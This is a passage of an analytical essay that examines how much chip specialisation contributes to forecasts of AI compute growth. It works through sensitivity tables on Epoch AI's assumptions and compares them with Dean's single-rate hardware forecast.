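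The prices are uncertain, but not enough to change this. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's revenue model gives about $30,000.

Part of the rise in GPU prices paid for a second die and more memory. A forecaster who ignores that part should also exclude the speed gained from the extra silicon. Another part went to Nvidia's profit margin, which competition could reduce. A forecaster could reasonably expect prices to rise more slowly from now on, but not assume that they had stayed flat.

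### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the total specialisation gain since 2022 when only one assumption changes. Each cell gives the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile.

| Assumption | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, ceiling of 250 | 2 / 6 / 100 | 5 / 64 / 250 |
| Ceiling of 50 | 2 / 6 / 50 | 5 / 50 / 50 |
| Ceiling of 10 | 2 / 6 / 10 | 5 / 10 / 10 |
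| Uniform distribution of yearly rates | 2 / 14 / 100 | 5 / 250 / 250 |
| Slows just below the ceiling | 2 / 6 / 83 | 5 / 56 / 250 |
| Slows steadily from the start | 2 / 5 / 23 | 4 / 19 / 110 |
| GPU prices rise by 0.08 OOM a year (gain per dollar) | 0.5 / 1.5 / 23 | 0.2 / 2.3 / 9 |

The ceiling doesn't affect the 2030 median. A ceiling of 10 or 50 almost determines the 2040 median, but lowering the ceiling from 250 to 50 changes that median little, because the median path has only just reached 64 by then.

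The uniform distribution has the same 80% interval as the original, 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year, but treats every rate between about 0.014 and 0.276 as equally likely. Its median rate is 0.145 instead of 0.10, a small difference that over 18 years is enough to raise the median gain to the ceiling of 250. The uniform distribution also removes the extreme high rates, so no run reaches the ceiling by 2030, compared with 6% in the original. By 2040, however, 54% of runs are at the ceiling, compared with 35% in the original. The median for 2040 therefore depends largely on the shape of the distribution, which is chosen by statistical convention.

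The two slowdown rows use different formulas. For a gain slowing just below the ceiling, the table borrows the formula that Epoch AI uses for algorithms:

gain = 250 × (1 − e^(−v ÷ 250))

where v is the gain without any limit. At a v of 64, the formula gives 56, so it hardly slows progress until the ceiling is close. For a steady slowdown, the yearly rate falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. Since 250 is 2.4 OOM, a path that has gained 1.2 OOM, or about 16-fold, improves at half its original rate. The median for 2040 falls from 64 to 19.

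A steady slowdown seems more realistic if designers make the easiest improvements first, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff's Bitcoin example suggests. But neither curve would fit a sudden jump from a new type of chip.

Rising prices have the largest effect on the median. The last row extends the nine-year price trend from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, using a fixed GPU lifetime for simplicity. Extending it to 2040 is probably too pessimistic, because it would make a GPU 27 times as expensive as in 2022. If prices rose until 2030 and then stayed level, the median gain per dollar in 2040 would be about 15.

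### What if designs and transistors don't improve independently?

The forecast samples the specialisation rate independently of the rate at which transistors improve. If the two were correlated, the forecast gains from specialisation would stay the same, but the range for total hardware progress could change greatly.

A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose specialisation adds either 0.05 or 0.15 OOM a year, with equal probability, and ordinary GPU progress adds either 0.06 or 0.16. GPU progress stops in 2033, and the gain from specialisation stops at 250-fold. The table gives the total gain in speed since 2022.

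| Relationship | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8, 50 (twice as likely) or 300 | 36, 460, 1,100 or 14,000 |
| Both fast or both slow | 8 or 300 | 36 or 14,000 |
| One fast, the other slow | 50 | 460 or 1,100 |

Progress in architecture and transistors could speed up or slow down together, because better transistors leave room for larger matrix units and more on-chip memory. But architecture could also improve faster when transistors improve more slowly, because designers then have a stronger reason to specialise and a specialised chip has more time to pay back its design cost. The move from Hopper to Blackwell fits this second possibility, since the manufacturing process hardly changed.

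Economies of scale may also offset slower design progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* argues that hardware will first get better and then cheaper, because companies can keep making a settled design for longer. A forecast that leaves out this effect overstates the cost of computation if specialisation ends early, although the saving would be small for chips that already sell in the millions.

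The second relationship seems more plausible over a few years, but over decades, specialisation for any fixed task probably needs better transistors, so specialisation and transistor progress would eventually slow down together. The forecast's range would therefore be narrower in the near term and wider in the long term than if they were independent.

### How much of the forecast comes from specialisation?

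The formulas in the appendix to Epoch AI's forecast imply these median growth rates for the late 2020s and the early 2040s:

| Source of growth | Late 2020s (OOM a year) | Early 2040s (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 0.37 | 0 |
| Higher spending | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary GPU progress | 0.11 | 0 |
| Specialisation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.79 | 0.11 |

In the late 2020s, specialisation supplies about an eighth of the growth in effective computation. If training transformative AI requires five more orders of magnitude of effective computation, growth of 0.79 orders of magnitude a year would provide them in 6.3 years. Without specialisation it would take 7.2 years, a delay of 11 months. This estimate leaves out the effect of specialisation on GPU lifetimes. Including it would make the delay even shorter at first.

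The appendix also seems to be out of date. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth to 146–246% a year, or about 0.47 OOM at the midpoint, but the printed formula still uses the old range. The formula for algorithms likewise uses the old poll instead of the measured rate of 0.4 OOM a year, which falls to about 0.27 after Epoch AI's adjustment for differences between computer vision and other AI. With the newer values, total growth is about 0.95 OOM a year, and specialisation accounts for a tenth of it.

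The newer spending rate also fits the observed growth in training computation better. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOM a year. The newer spending rate, ordinary GPU progress and specialisation add up to 0.68, while the appendix's values add up to only 0.42. The estimate for algorithms may now be too low, though. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an Epoch AI paper which found that the computation language models need for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 each year, or 0.40 to 0.45 OOM.

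In the median case, specialisation provides nearly all the remaining growth by the early 2040s. Ordinary GPU progress ends around 2033 and algorithms reach their median limit of 5.2 orders of magnitude around 2036, while specialisation continues until 2046. Epoch AI limits spending on a single training run to a median of 0.14% of the world's yearly output, or about $165 billion in 2023. At the appendix's growth rate, spending reaches this limit around 2039 and then grows only with the world economy. At the newer growth rate, it reaches the limit around 2030, and specialisation becomes important much sooner.

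The assumed rate of specialisation affects only the slower runs of the forecast. Half of all runs reach transformative AI by 2029, when specialisation still contributes little, but 10% take until 2084 or later. The exact rate therefore hardly matters for judging whether transformative AI is likely by 2030, but it matters much more to someone who thinks the required computation is far out of reach, or that investors will soon stop paying for larger training runs.

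Spending growth could slow before spending reaches a limit set by world output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing projects adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build them. On the current trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, roughly halving the growth rate of its equipment. Training runs could still grow quickly for a while if the company used a larger share of its equipment for each one.

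### Should forecasters use a single rate instead?

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, doesn't separate the gains from specialisation from those from better transistors. It multiplies two yearly growth rates, 1.35-fold for chip efficiency and 1.65-fold for chip production, so the total supply of new computation grows about 2.25-fold a year. Efficiency means performance per unit of chip area, so larger dies don't count as better technology.

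Dean checks the 1.35 against Nvidia's plans. He projected that its Rubin GPU would do 6,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 6 times as many as the H100, with 2.4 times the die area. The gain in efficiency is therefore 2.5 times in three years, which matches 1.35 a year. He divides the step from Blackwell to Rubin into a factor of 1.2 for die size, 1.7 for the new process and 1.1 for everything else. (These multiply to 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4 he gives for the whole step.)

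His figures also give a rough rate of improvement from architecture. A Blackwell GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with about twice the silicon, so it is 1.25 times as fast per unit of silicon, and little of that gain comes from better transistors. Multiplying by the 1.1-fold gain for Rubin gives about 1.4 in three years, or 0.05 OOM a year. This is half the median rate in Epoch AI's forecast, but it leaves out shorter number formats. A single switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training during those years would add another 0.10 OOM a year.

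Dean makes a small adjustment for new specialised chips. He expects AI companies to automate some chip design in 2027 and to make more chips just for running models, which raises his estimate of the average chip's efficiency that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. He also projects that the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Computing power per dollar would then improve by 35% a year, the same rate he forecasts for efficiency.

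Over five years, the choice of rate makes a moderate difference:

| Hardware rate | Yearly growth | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, performance per chip area | 35% | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, measured performance per dollar since 2023 | 49% | 7.3 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, speed at the median | 63% | 11.5 |

A single rate of total progress has the advantage that researchers can measure it from chips' speeds, sizes and prices. Dividing that progress wrongly between process and architecture doesn't change the total. Estimating the two parts separately and adding them, as Epoch AI did, counts any overlap twice and makes the total too high. *Transformative AI and Compute* makes a related point about Moore's law, that one can say computing performance doubled without tying it to transistor counts.

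The drawback of a single rate is that it doesn't show when the trend will end. This matters little for Dean's forecast, which stops in 2027, but it matters for a forecast to 2050 because transistor shrinking, shorter number formats and lower profit margins have different limits. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is a compromise: she used one doubling time of 2.5 years, but set a limit of six orders of magnitude by considering transistors, chip design and economies of scale separately.

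Splitting the rate also helps when a new kind of chip arrives. Suppose a chip that cuts the cost of running models tenfold, but doesn't help with training, takes over half the market. An average rate would show a large improvement even for developers whose training costs hadn't changed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that measures such as FLOP/s and bandwidth will become less comparable as chips move away from the GPU and TPU pattern. It recommends tracking each type of accelerator separately. This takes more data than companies usually publish, and a forecaster would still have to guess which types will succeed.
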